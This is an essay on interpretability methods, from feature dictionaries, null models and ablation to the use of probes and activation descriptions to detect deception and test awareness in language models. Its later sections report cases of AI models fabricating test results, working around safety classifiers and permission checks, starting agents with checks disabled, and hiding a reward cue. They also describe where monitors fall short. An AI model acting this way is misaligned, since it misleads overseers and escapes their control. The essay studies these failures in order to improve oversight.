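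To see whether real features were combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features from the first. It represented each direction as a sum of about four components from a dictionary of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into components for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time.

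These results are good evidence that many features are not basic units. But the components explained only 55 percent of the variation in the directions, which leaves much of what distinguishes the features unexplained. The study also covered only two fairly small language models and no very large dictionaries. Leask and colleagues don't claim that canonical units are impossible. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that best suits the task.

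### Features with gaps and duplicates

Feature absorption occurs when, for example, a "maths" feature is inactive on algebra because an "algebra" feature has taken its place. The autoencoder can use one fewer active feature on algebra by including the direction for maths in the "algebra" feature. The "maths" feature then represents maths other than algebra, but a label based on its strongest examples is unlikely to mention the exception.

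*A is for Absorption* (2024) studied features for a word's first letter, where the right answer is easy to check. To detect splitting, it tested whether two features identified a letter much better than one, which was true for L but not for N. It also measured how often other features took over from the main first-letter features, which happened more in dictionaries that were larger or had fewer features active at a time.

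In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) describe what they call feature sharding, in which several features have almost the same effect on the network but respond in different contexts. In one dictionary, they found a feature that was active on "the" and another that was active on possessives such as "whose". The first activated 316 times and the second 57 times, but they activated on the same token only 7 times. Yet adding either feature to the network's activations made the word "aim" more likely. A researcher who labelled the features only by their inputs would miss this similarity.

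Zhang and Wang also tested whether the dominant features, those that account for most of a dictionary's activity, are the easiest to interpret. They sampled more than 28,000 features from over 600 autoencoders. A language model used each feature's label to predict how three passages would rank by how strongly they activated the feature. It got the order right 61.8 percent of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1 percent for the rest, compared with about 17 percent for guessing. The difference is small, but it means researchers can't assume the most active features have the most accurate labels.

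Their framework also depends on a list of concepts, so changing the unit doesn't remove the need for a vocabulary. They define a good dictionary as one whose features match concepts one to one, but the researcher has to choose how detailed the concepts should be. A feature for dogs of all breeds has one meaning if "dog" is on the list and several if the list contains only breeds.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

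A dictionary that described every activation perfectly might still not describe how the model works, because the activations reflect patterns in the data, some of which the model may not use.

Suppose a network predicts ice cream sales from day length and temperature, and uses each separately. Over a year, these two numbers trace a loop, because the warmest weather comes after the longest days. A sparse autoencoder could cover this loop with 12 features, each active for about a month. Labels such as "January" and "February" would be accurate, but the network doesn't use the month to make its prediction.

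The colour and shape example has the same problem. If later layers read colour and shape separately, the "blue square" feature describes a common pattern of activations rather than a variable the model uses. Researchers have to find out what later layers do with the activations, because looking at more examples of blue squares can't reveal this.

One approach is to include more of the network's computation when searching for features. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, describes transcoders, which learn to predict the output of part of a layer from its input. They should give more weight to information that that part uses. But Grindrod notes that transcoders and sparse autoencoders usually find many of the same features, so this approach may only partly solve the problem.

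This problem matters more when researchers infer a unit's role in the network than when they use its activity to infer the state it indicates. Activity in the "January" feature would be strong evidence that the input came from January, whether or not the network used that feature. Similarly, a "blue square" feature can detect blue squares reliably without being a basic unit. Researchers would be wrong only if they concluded that the network reasons about months or blue squares.

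### Must every feature have a simple meaning?

Smith (2024) criticizes the "strong feature hypothesis," the view that a model represents everything it computes as directions, each with a meaning that people can understand on its own. If that were true, a complete list of features would completely describe the model. The weaker claim that *many* concepts have their own directions has much better support.

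There are several reasons to doubt the strong hypothesis. Some parts of a calculation may not correspond to anything in the input or output. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a variable to count the repetitions, but someone who looked only at the text that activated this variable might never work out what it did. A model could also behave as if it knew a rule without representing that rule anywhere. A chess program might always move its knights correctly by combining many smaller calculations, without any feature that represents how knights move.

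Some features may not be single directions either. Leask and colleagues mention earlier work in which a group of GPT-2 features for the days of the week formed a circle. A researcher who labelled each feature separately would miss the circle. Existing features may still be useful, but these objections make it risky to conclude that a model lacks a concept just because its dictionary has no feature for it.

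Grindrod argues that features need not be the basic parts of word meanings, even though adding them together reproduces a word's activations. Grindrod compares this to printing each English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting every sheet into ten columns. We could rebuild all the words from the columns, but the columns would not be parts of their meanings.

The features of real words don't look much like basic meanings either. Grindrod looked at the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick* and found four main features for it in the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied. The four features responded to forms of "grow", words ending in "-ing", words that predict "me" or "myself", and verbs related to the body. The first feature contains most of the word's meaning, and the others mainly describe how the sentence uses it.

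Grindrod instead defends holism, the view that words get their meanings from their relations to other words. Features fit this view as further points in the same network of similarities, as long as they are countable. This condition could fail because there is always another direction between any two, but Grindrod replies that most of these directions mean nothing. For instance, there is no reason to expect a meaningful feature halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning".

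Grindrod's argument is about word meaning, so it doesn't settle which units a model computes with. But it weakens one reason for treating features as basic, which is that they have understandable labels and add up to the right activations. If the argument is right, a label such as "salt" is incomplete until we know which other features are nearby.

### How far the analogy goes

In both reuse and superposition, one part has many uses, which makes its activity less selective. Researchers in both fields have therefore studied combinations of parts. Reuse is a hypothesis about which circuits the brain uses for which tasks, while superposition is a hypothesis about how a network represents more features than it has neurons. A reused circuit could perform the same operation every time it is active. With superposition, a neuron's activation at a single moment can be the sum of contributions from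 several features.

This difference affects where researchers should look for a better label. If a brain region is reused, they can reasonably ask what its tasks have in common, as Price and Friston do, because the answer may reveal how the region works. But a neuron that is active for cats and taxes because of superposition may have no common function. In that case, an invented label such as "things people complain about" would be an attempt to explain an accident of how the network stores its features.

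fMRI alone can't determine whether superposition also occurs in the brain, because a voxel that responds to two tasks may contain two separate groups of cells. That would be neither superposition nor reuse of the same circuit. *Adaptive coding in the human brain* measured how often the voxels most important for distinguishing objects in one task were also among the most important in another. The average was 23.9 percent in the multiple demand network. This is close to a figure of 24 percent for individual prefrontal neurons in animal research, but the similarity doesn't show that the same neurons were responsible in people.

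Recordings from individual neurons provide a closer comparison. Some neurons have mixed selectivity, meaning they respond to several aspects of a task at once. Klindt and colleagues argue that brains may use superposition too. They report that combinations of neurons were on average easier to interpret than single neurons, both in artificial networks and in recordings of neurons responding to images. That result is compatible with superposition, but it could also occur if a brain had enough neurons for every feature and spread each feature across several of them.

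## Testing a proposed role with null models and interventions

A feature with an accurate label may still play no part in what a model does. Before assigning it a role, researchers need to run their analysis on a null model, a system in which nothing plays that role, to see whether it produces the same evidence. They also need to intervene on the feature to see whether changing it changes the model's behaviour.

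### A dead salmon in the scanner

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They compared each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest. At a threshold of p < 0.001, 16 of 8,064 voxels counted as active, several of them in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

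Chance alone would produce about eight active voxels at that threshold. The team had also smoothed the images, a standard step that makes neighbouring voxels more alike, so false positives tend to form clusters that look like small active regions. When the team corrected for the number of tests, no voxels passed, even at a much more lenient threshold.

Many researchers at the time did not correct for multiple comparisons. The journal version, *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, reports that 74 percent of 260 relevant fMRI studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had done so. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 presenters had.

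False positives also weaken later reverse inferences. Suppose a region is truly active in 20 percent of studies of a process and 5 percent of other studies, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. If noise produces false activity in 10 percent of the remaining studies in each group, the observed rates become 28 and 14.5 percent, and the ratio falls to 1.9.

### Random networks as a baseline

Méloux and colleagues propose a similar check for neural networks:

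1. Apply an interpretability method to the trained network and record its score.
2. Replace the network's weights with random ones and apply the same method again.
3. Repeat this with B random networks and calculate p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

One null-model test on BERT used a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probe did much better than guessing on every layer of the trained model, but it was not significantly better on any layer than probes trained on 20 random versions of BERT.

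A network with random weights still converts different words into different activations, so a probe trained on labelled reviews can learn which activations go with words like "wonderful" even though the network has learned nothing.

This result doesn't rule out that BERT represents sentiment. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer had to beat all of them to meet the usual 0.05 threshold. The trained model's advantage also grew in later layers. But a probe's success alone is poor evidence that training created such a representation. A trained model can pass this test, as BERT's middle layers did when the probe had to identify parts of speech.

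The salmon and the random BERT illustrate different errors. The apparent activity in the salmon's voxels was noise and would probably not reappear in a second scan. A random network can contain real information that would also help classify new reviews, so correcting for multiple comparisons would not remove it.

The right null model therefore depends on the claim. Shuffling the labels tests whether a result is noise, while randomising all the weights tests whether it depends on training. To test whether a model's later layers add information, researchers can keep the trained representations of individual words and randomise the rest of the model. Méloux and colleagues did this to test whether a small language model encodes the locations of places. The word representations already contained some information about location, but the final layers of the trained model contained significantly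 more than those of the partly randomised versions.

Labels for sparse autoencoder features can fail the same kind of check. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. A language model then labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and used the labels to judge which tokens activated them. For the largest model, the labels scored about as well on the randomised versions as on the trained one. Scores were near chance only in a control where each token received new random numbers every time it appeared.

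The labels for the random networks may well be accurate. Many of those features responded to only one or a few tokens, so a label such as "the word 'river'" would fit them. In the trained models, but not the random ones, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a random baseline along with some measure of how abstract the features are. The standard scores do sometimes differ between trained and random networks, since random versions of the smaller models scored relatively low.

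### Changing the task and changing the part

Even a feature that exists only because of training may not contribute to the behaviour researchers associate with it. A car's speedometer needle rises whenever the car speeds up, but removing the needle would not slow the car.

The philosopher Carl Craver's account of mechanisms combines two kinds of experiment. In a top-down experiment, researchers start the behaviour and observe the part, as when they scan someone doing a task. In a bottom-up experiment, they change the part and observe the behaviour, as in ablation or brain stimulation. Under Craver's criterion, called mutual manipulability, the part belongs to the mechanism if starting the behaviour changes the part and changing the part changes the behaviour. If only one of the experiments shows an effect, it remains open whether the part belongs.

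In *Interlevel Experiments and Multilevel Mechanisms in the Neuroscience of Memory*, Craver (2002) uses research on rats and mice to explain the weakness of each kind of evidence. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus fire whenever the rat enters a particular place, which suggests that they form a map. But something else could cause both their firing and the rat's ability to find its way.

Researchers therefore deleted the gene for a receptor in one part of the hippocampus in mice. The mice had trouble learning the location of a platform hidden under water, and the cells' map became less precise. This is better evidence, but the deletion might have damaged the cells in other ways. In a third experiment, researchers gave adult mice more of a form of the receptor that is common in young mice. These mice learned faster and remembered for longer, which accidental damage is unlikely to explain.

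Critics objected that nobody can intervene on a whole behaviour separately from its parts, because the parts make up the behaviour. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, reply that a top-down experiment intervenes on the input that starts the behaviour, such as a tap on a worm's head. They count a part as belonging to the mechanism if it lies on a causal path from the input to the output. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* (2026) objects that this reduces being part of a mechanism to being an intermediate cause. This may trouble philosophers of mechanism, but interpretability researchers are usually looking for intermediate causes.

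The revised account also requires the part's activity to match in the two kinds of experiment. Suppose a neuron fires in irregular bursts when someone taps the worm's head, and the worm turns when researchers stimulate that neuron at a steady 80 pulses per second. Both count as "activation", but the firing patterns differ, so the stimulation doesn't show what the bursts do.

Interpretability experiments often push activations outside their normal range. If a feature's activation normally ranges from 0 to 5, raising it to 50 shows the effect of an activation of 50, which may differ from the feature's effect within its normal range. Setting a neuron to zero can also take it outside its normal range.

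### Selective units are not always important

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos and colleagues (2018) ablated units in image classifiers and found that selectivity was a poor guide to how much a unit contributed to classification. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity for one class and the damage from ablating it was only 0.095. In networks trained on photographs, ablating highly selective groups of units did no more damage than ablating unselective ones.

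*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) pointed out that overall accuracy can hide damage to a single class. If a network recognises 1,000 classes and ablating a unit lowers accuracy on beds by 50 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 points. When damage was measured class by class, a unit's selectivity predicted reasonably well which classes would suffer. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) found that deleting selective units made a network worse at the category they were selective for but better at the others. These changes would partly cancel out in an overall score.

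Redundancy can also hide a unit's importance. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites a study in which ablating single units reproduced Morcos's result, but ablating many units together suggested that selectivity was useful. Ablation also tests only networks trained with the unit in place, so it can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units. Leavitt and Morcos addressed this by rewarding or penalising selectivity during training. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), encouraging selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks, while discouraging it made them more robust to natural image distortions.

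Recent studies still disagree, partly because they measure different things. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports a case where selective units were also important. Suppressing the 10 percent of units most selective for faces impaired the model's recognition of faces, and activating face-selective regions biased its responses towards faces whatever the picture showed. The study avoided two of the problems with the earlier work by suppressing many units together and measuring the effect on face recognition.

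*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) found the opposite in the late layers of another image classifier. Information about the class was easier to find in the activations there than in earlier layers, but the most active features tended to work against the classification.

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, searched two small Gemma models for features that cause wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, using eight question sets. Feature activations predicted errors moderately well, with an average AUROC of 0.72. The team then excluded features that depended heavily on the answer letter, the prompt's wording, the order of the answers or the text's topic and length. Further checks left 55 features to test, not counting a separate set chosen using the right answers.

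The team set each feature to zero, to its average or to a higher value, and did the same to randomly chosen active features. The margin is the model's score for the right answer minus its highest score for any wrong answer.

| Changes made at the question or the answer options | Selected features | Random active features |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the change in margin | 0.187 | 0.146 |
| Wrong answers that became right | 0.189% | 0.058% |

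The selected features therefore had more influence on the answers than random ones, but intervening on them did not reduce errors overall. Across 41,280 interventions, 35 wrong answers became right and 36 right answers became wrong. At the last token of the prompt, however, the selected features changed the margin less than random ones did.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also tested an adapted version of an earlier method for finding error-related features. It predicted errors and produced much larger changes in the margin, but did not correct significantly more answers. Of its 711 features, 95.5 percent failed the team's screen for dependence on format and topic. This high failure rate partly reflects the strictness of the screen, which rejected any feature that ranked in the top fifth on any of four measures. If the measures were independent, 59 percent of all features would fail in any one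 setting (1 − 0.8⁴).

### From represented to used to role

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates several claims that researchers often conflate. To show that a component *represents* some information, researchers need only be able to recover the information from its activity. To show that the network *uses* the information, they need evidence that changing it changes later processing or behaviour. To establish the component's *role*, they must also show which operation it performs.

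Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, illustrate the difference between representation and use with a pond. If someone throws in block letters that spell a word, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nothing in the pond uses it. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they decode information from a brain region that may not use it.

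Identifying a component's role is harder than showing that the model uses it, because one effect can fit several roles. Suppose ablating an attention head makes a model worse at addition. The head might add digits, copy them to where another component adds them, or mark where the answer should go. These proposals make different predictions. If the head copies digits, replacing its activation with one from "46 + 12" while the model processes "35 + 12" should make later components behave as if the first number were 46. If it only marks the position of the answer, the swap should change nothing.

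Vilas and colleagues describe a case in which researchers used experiments to trace factual knowledge in a GPT model to certain middle layers, but probably misjudged the role of those layers. The finding suggested editing those layers to change a fact, but a later study found that a fact's location was a poor guide to where an edit would work. Vilas and colleagues suggest that the earlier work never specified, step by step, how the model produced the fact.

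Hu and colleagues add two further steps: working out how the roles depend on each other, then checking which parts of the explanation survive in other conditions or in networks trained from a different random start. They also recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and asking at every step how much the result depends on the measurement method. These principles are a sensible guide to what is still missing from an explanation, but they don't specify how much evidence is enough.

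### When interventions mislead

Networks can partly compensate for ablation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), cited by Hu and colleagues, found that after they ablated attention heads, later components made up for some of the loss, by an amount that varied between inputs. If a head adds 3 to the right answer's score and later components add 2 more once it is removed, the score falls by only 1. A researcher who measured only the final score would underestimate the head's normal contribution by two thirds.

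Craver and colleagues give a similar example with kidneys. Removing one may not affect the concentration of the blood, because the other takes over, even though both normally help regulate it. A small effect from ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component has no role.

An intervention can also exaggerate a part's role. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts singing immediately. Permanently destroying the region also disrupts singing, but the birds recover, so they can sing without it. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing disturbs the circuits that receive the region's signals, so its immediate effect doesn't isolate what the region does.

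Ablating a component of a network resembles the sudden silencing, because the rest of the network cannot adapt through further training. Researchers could imitate the permanent lesion by ablating the component, continuing to train the network and seeing whether the lost ability returns. Recovery would show that the network can regain the ability without the component, but not that the component played no role before the ablation.

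Combining interventions can reveal redundancy. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to remember a planned movement through a short delay. When researchers briefly silenced a motor area on one side of the brain, its activity soon returned to the pattern for the planned movement. When they silenced both sides, the pattern did not return before the delay ended. This suggests that either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing only one side could not have shown.

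### Adding an intervention to the calculation

An intervention result is further evidence with a likelihood ratio of its own. Let R mean that a component has the proposed role, A that it is active on the relevant inputs, and D that ablating it damages the relevant behaviour. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(A | R) / P(A | not R) × P(D | R, A) / P(D | not R, A)

The last denominator is the intervention's false-positive rate, the chance that ablating an active component causes damage even though the component doesn't have the role. Researchers can estimate it by ablating other components that are active on the same inputs. Inactive components would make poor controls, because zeroing a component that is already at zero changes nothing.

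In this invented example, the prior probability that the component has the role is 0.1, the activation has a likelihood ratio of 5, and ablation causes damage in 60 percent of cases where the component has the role.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio of the latest result | Probability of the role |
|---|---|---|
| Activation only | 5 | 0.36 |
| Activation, then damage (false-positive rate 10%) | 6 | 0.77 |
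| Activation, then damage (false-positive rate 40%) | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| Activation, then no damage (false-positive rate 10%) | 0.44 | 0.20 |

A large effect from ablating a component is weak evidence for its proposed role if ablating other active components often has the same effect. Self-repair can also make the absence of damage weak evidence against the role. If it reduced the chance that ablation causes damage from 60 to 30 percent, finding no damage would lower the probability of the role only from 0.36 to 0.30.

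The random features that Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested are controls of this kind, but they did not exactly match the selected features in how often they were active or how large a change each intervention made. After statistical adjustment for intervention size and context, the selected features still had a larger effect on the margin at the answer options, but not reliably at the question.

Random controls also provide little evidence against a specific rival role. Suppose a component is proposed to perform addition, but it might instead help the model follow instructions of any kind. If ablation would damage addition 60 percent of the time for an addition component and 80 percent for an instruction-following one, observing the damage slightly favours the rival. Testing other tasks as well is more informative. If the chance of damaging addition while leaving those tasks intact is 50 percent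 for an addition component and 5 percent for an instruction-following one, that result favours addition by 10 to 1.

### What is possible in brains and in networks

Neuroscientists can shuffle labels or analyse pure noise, but these checks don't show how much information a region would pass on from its inputs without any learning. Testing that would require scanning a brain with the same anatomy but random connections, which nobody can do. Researchers with access to an artificial neural network's weights can run this kind of control by randomising all or only some of them.

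Interventions on brains are less precise than interventions on artificial neural networks. Magnetic stimulation affects an area of tissue, and strokes and injuries rarely follow the borders of a single region. Animal researchers can target particular receptors with drugs, remove genes, or use light to control genetically modified neurons. In an artificial network, researchers can set one component to any value and then restore the original exactly. They can also retrain the network under different conditions, as Leavitt and Morcos did.

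In a neural network, it is practical for researchers to ablate every component separately, but not every combination. A model with 1,000 attention heads has 499,500 pairs of heads and about 166 million groups of three. To find heads that can replace each other, researchers still need a hypothesis about which ones to ablate together.

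## Inferring what a model is doing from its internal activity

Lindstrom inferred love from activity in the insula, and AI companies now make the same kind of inference about their models. When an internal signal whose meaning they think they know appears in a new conversation, they conclude that the model is deceiving someone or has recognised that it is being tested.

To measure the likelihood ratio of such a signal, researchers need conversations in which they already know whether the model was in the state the signal is meant to detect. They can usually check whether a conversation is about deception, but checking whether the model is deceiving anyone is much harder.

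### Labelled features

The simplest signal is a feature that already has a label. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports on the model's testing. *Section 4b*, part of an online summary of the card, describes a monitor that regularly sampled transcripts from the model's training, using features for concepts such as deception, distress, test awareness and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded). *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, reports that the monitor flagged transcripts with activations at the 99th percentile, including episodes of manipulation and bypassing security.

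The likelihood ratio here is the share of transcripts with the state that the monitor flags, divided by the share of transcripts without the state that it flags. A percentile threshold limits this ratio. If the monitor flags the top 1 percent of transcripts and the state is rare, it flags about 1 percent of the transcripts without the state, so the ratio can't exceed about 100 even if the monitor flags every transcript with the state. The ratio could be much lower, and researchers can measure it only by running the monitor on known cases.

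### Trained probes

Researchers can instead train a probe, or classifier, on activations from examples with and without the state. A common type, the logistic probe, calculates a weighted score as brain decoders do and converts it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

If the probe is well calibrated, p is the probability of the state at the base rate in its training data. Let π be the share of training examples with the state. Then:

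likelihood ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [π / (1 − π)]

With equal numbers of examples with and without the state, the prior odds are 1, so an output of 0.99 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 99. If the state occurs in 1 of 10,000 real conversations, the same output corresponds to a probability of about 1 percent that the state is present.

Researchers can use a probe without relying on anyone's label for a feature, but what the probe detects depends on its training examples. If they train a probe for deception on examples produced by telling a model to lie, it may learn to detect the instruction instead of deception.

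Probes can also miss information. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, taught a language model facts about invented people and trained logistic probes to read those facts from its activations. For people not used to train the probes, accuracy averaged 25 percent across six kinds of fact, each with at most ten possible answers. If there were ten equally common answers and errors were evenly spread, a probe's answer would have a likelihood ratio of only 3.

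### Descriptions in sentences

Features and probes detect only concepts that already have a label or a training set. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present a method from Anthropic that produces free text instead. It uses two language models, both made from copies of the model under study:

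1. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single activation, h, and writes a description of it, z.
2. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training adjusts both to reduce the average squared difference between h and the rebuilt activation.

Before this training, the team taught both models with summaries of the text leading up to each activation, because untrained copies wrote nonsense. The finished autoencoders explained 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

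Training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activation, whether or not the description is true. Many details in the descriptions are false, and the rate of false details did not fall during training. For a text about Korean historical records, for instance, the verbalizer's description included a source that does not appear in the text. Claims were more often right when they concerned the general theme or recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

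A reading now counts as positive if the description mentions the state. To measure how well such readings detect test awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and had another model judge whether the descriptions for those tokens mentioned a test. A single mention was enough to flag the transcript. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97 percent of 186 descriptions.

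The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being in a test. If the method flagged 20 percent of an evaluation's transcripts, a flag would be five times as likely there as in ordinary coding, a likelihood ratio of 5. But with only 50 transcripts from real use, the actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 14 percent, so the ratio could be between about 1.5 and 40.

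Another problem is that this ratio measures evidence that a transcript came from an evaluation, not evidence that the model represented it as one. The team therefore changed how obvious the tests were. For example, they rewrote a chemistry exam question as a message from someone who had just made the compound. On all 11 evaluations they rewrote, the rate of positive readings fell or stayed the same, although some differences were within the noise. Steering the model towards or away from test awareness also moved the rate in the expected direction.

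These checks support using the readings to compare evaluations, but they don't calibrate the readings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a rate of 20 percent doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20 percent of the time.

### Whose knowledge is in the description?

A verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge, so it might describe what it knows instead of what the activation contains. Li and colleagues tested for this problem in two earlier methods, Patchscopes and LIT, using models with about 8 billion parameters. Unlike Patchscopes, LIT trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations.

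LIT and Patchscopes, which describe a model's activations in words, were retested on a standard set of questions, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1, LIT answered 64 percent correctly and Patchscopes 38 percent. The same model also scored 64 percent when given the original text without the activations. Success on this test is therefore no evidence that a description reveals anything beyond the text.

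The invented people provided a stricter test, because only the target model had learned about them. LIT named the right country 72 percent of the time when their nationalities and tastes matched the stereotypes suggested by their names, but only 3 percent of the time when the facts were shuffled among the people. When the facts were invented too, both methods scored zero.

In the reverse test, the describing model learned about the invented people and the target model did not. LIT still gave correct answers 12 to 45 percent of the time, depending on the question, and Patchscopes 24 to 50 percent. Some of these answers could be lucky guesses from a short list, but none could have come from facts stored in the target, because it had not learned them. If a describing model would make the same claim regardless of what the target had learned, the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1 as evidence of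 what the target had learned.

Li and colleagues did not test natural language autoencoders, which, unlike the methods they did test, are trained to rebuild activations. There is also some direct evidence that the descriptions these autoencoders produce can capture information the target model uses. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt revealed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted that change back into activations and added it to the model, odd answers became more common.

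A verbalizer that starts as a copy of its target shares nearly all of the target's knowledge, so it is hard to tell which model's knowledge a description contains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes a chat in which the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game. The model reported that one version of the opponent "wins decisively" in its tests, although it had no tools to run any. At those words, the verbalizer described the passage as a "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary". The transcript alone proves that the model fabricated the result. The description is evidence that the model also represented the claim as fabricated, unless the verbalizer inferred this from an activation that recorded only a coding chat without tools.

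### Deception as a topic and deception as a state

Both Claude Code transcripts flagged for test awareness were conversations about designing evaluations. The readings correctly detected the topic, but that was no reason to think the model believed it was being tested.

Features have the same ambiguity. Templeton and colleagues found that many features respond both to examples of something and to discussion of it, for example to both code with a security flaw and an essay about security flaws. They also found features for lying and deception, and cautioned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different.

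To separate topic from state, researchers need four kinds of conversation:

| | Deception is the topic | Something else is the topic |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceives | It lies about whether it lied earlier | It invents a test result |
| The model is honest | It summarises a novel about a fraudster | It reports a real test result |

Suppose a feature is active in 90 percent of conversations about deception and 1 percent of all others, whether or not the model is honest. If researchers compare lies in conversations about deception with honest reports on other topics, they will find a likelihood ratio of 90. If they hold the topic constant, they will find a ratio of 1. In real use, the feature might still be weak evidence that the model is lying. If 10 percent of the conversations in which the model lies are about deception, compared with 1 percent of those in which it is honest, the ratio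 is 0.099/0.0189, or about 5.

In one example from the Mythos Preview card, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, the feature activated on terms like "dishonest". The activation could be a sign of something like guilt, or just a response to a word about wrongdoing. Putting the same words into a transcript where the model does nothing wrong would help to distinguish the two.

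Even when a reading of a model's activations reflects more than the topic of the text, it can fit several internal states. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a test in which a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code execution tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Descriptions of its activations referred to deception, but only at the token where it gave the answer. The team interpreted this as a sign that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. A separate analysis with sparse autoencoder features supported part of this account by showing that the model had computed 491 before calling the tool and relied more on that answer than on the tool's.

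### How rare states change the calculation

Some behaviour that developers most want to detect is very rare. Anthropic reports that in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions, it caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks, and occasionally starting other agents with the checks turned off. The true rate could be higher, since monitoring may miss cases.

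If a state occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations, its prior odds are 1 to 9,999. A signal therefore needs a likelihood ratio of 9,999 to reach even odds, and about 90,000 to reach 90 percent. Here is what happens in a million conversations, 100 of them with the state, if the signal detects 90 percent of real cases:

| Likelihood ratio | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Probability that a flag is right |
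|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 89,991 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 90 | 8,999 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 90 | 900 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 90 | 90 | 50% |

Showing that a signal has a likelihood ratio of 10,000 takes a lot of data. With a sensitivity of 90 percent, the false-alarm rate has to be 0.009 percent. If researchers see no false alarms in n conversations without the state, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, so they would need about 33,000 such conversations with no false alarms to show that the rate is that low.

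Repeated activations of a deception feature could together provide strong evidence of deception if they were independent once we know whether the model is deceiving anyone. Eleven such activations, each with the likelihood ratio of 2.3 that Poldrack found for Broca's area, would have a combined ratio of about 9,500. But activations in the same conversation are rarely independent in this way. In a discussion of a novel about a fraudster, whatever activates the feature on the first page will probably activate it on the second.

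In the extreme case, suppose that 1 percent of honest conversations are about deception and activate the feature at every token, while other honest conversations never activate it. If real deception also activates it at every token, the first activation has a likelihood ratio of 100 in favor of deception. Each later activation has a ratio of 1, because it was certain to follow whether the conversation was honest or deceptive, so fifty activations provide no more evidence than one.

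Another way to deal with rarity is to raise the prior. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders mostly on Mythos 5.1 transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had already flagged. If one in five of those transcripts contained the state, a reading with a likelihood ratio of only 5 would raise the probability from 20 to 56 percent. This works only if the flag and the reading are independent in the same sense, because a suspicious word that triggered both would be counted twice.

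### Test awareness in system cards

Recent system cards use internal readings to estimate how often a model recognises that it is being tested. In one case from the Mythos 5.1 card, the model talked for many simulated months with a user who had become dependent on it, and kept encouraging the user to rely on friends, family and a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but descriptions of the activations referred to it as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". Much later, the model briefly considered in its written reasoning whether the scenario was a roleplay or a test, which makes the earlier readings more credible.

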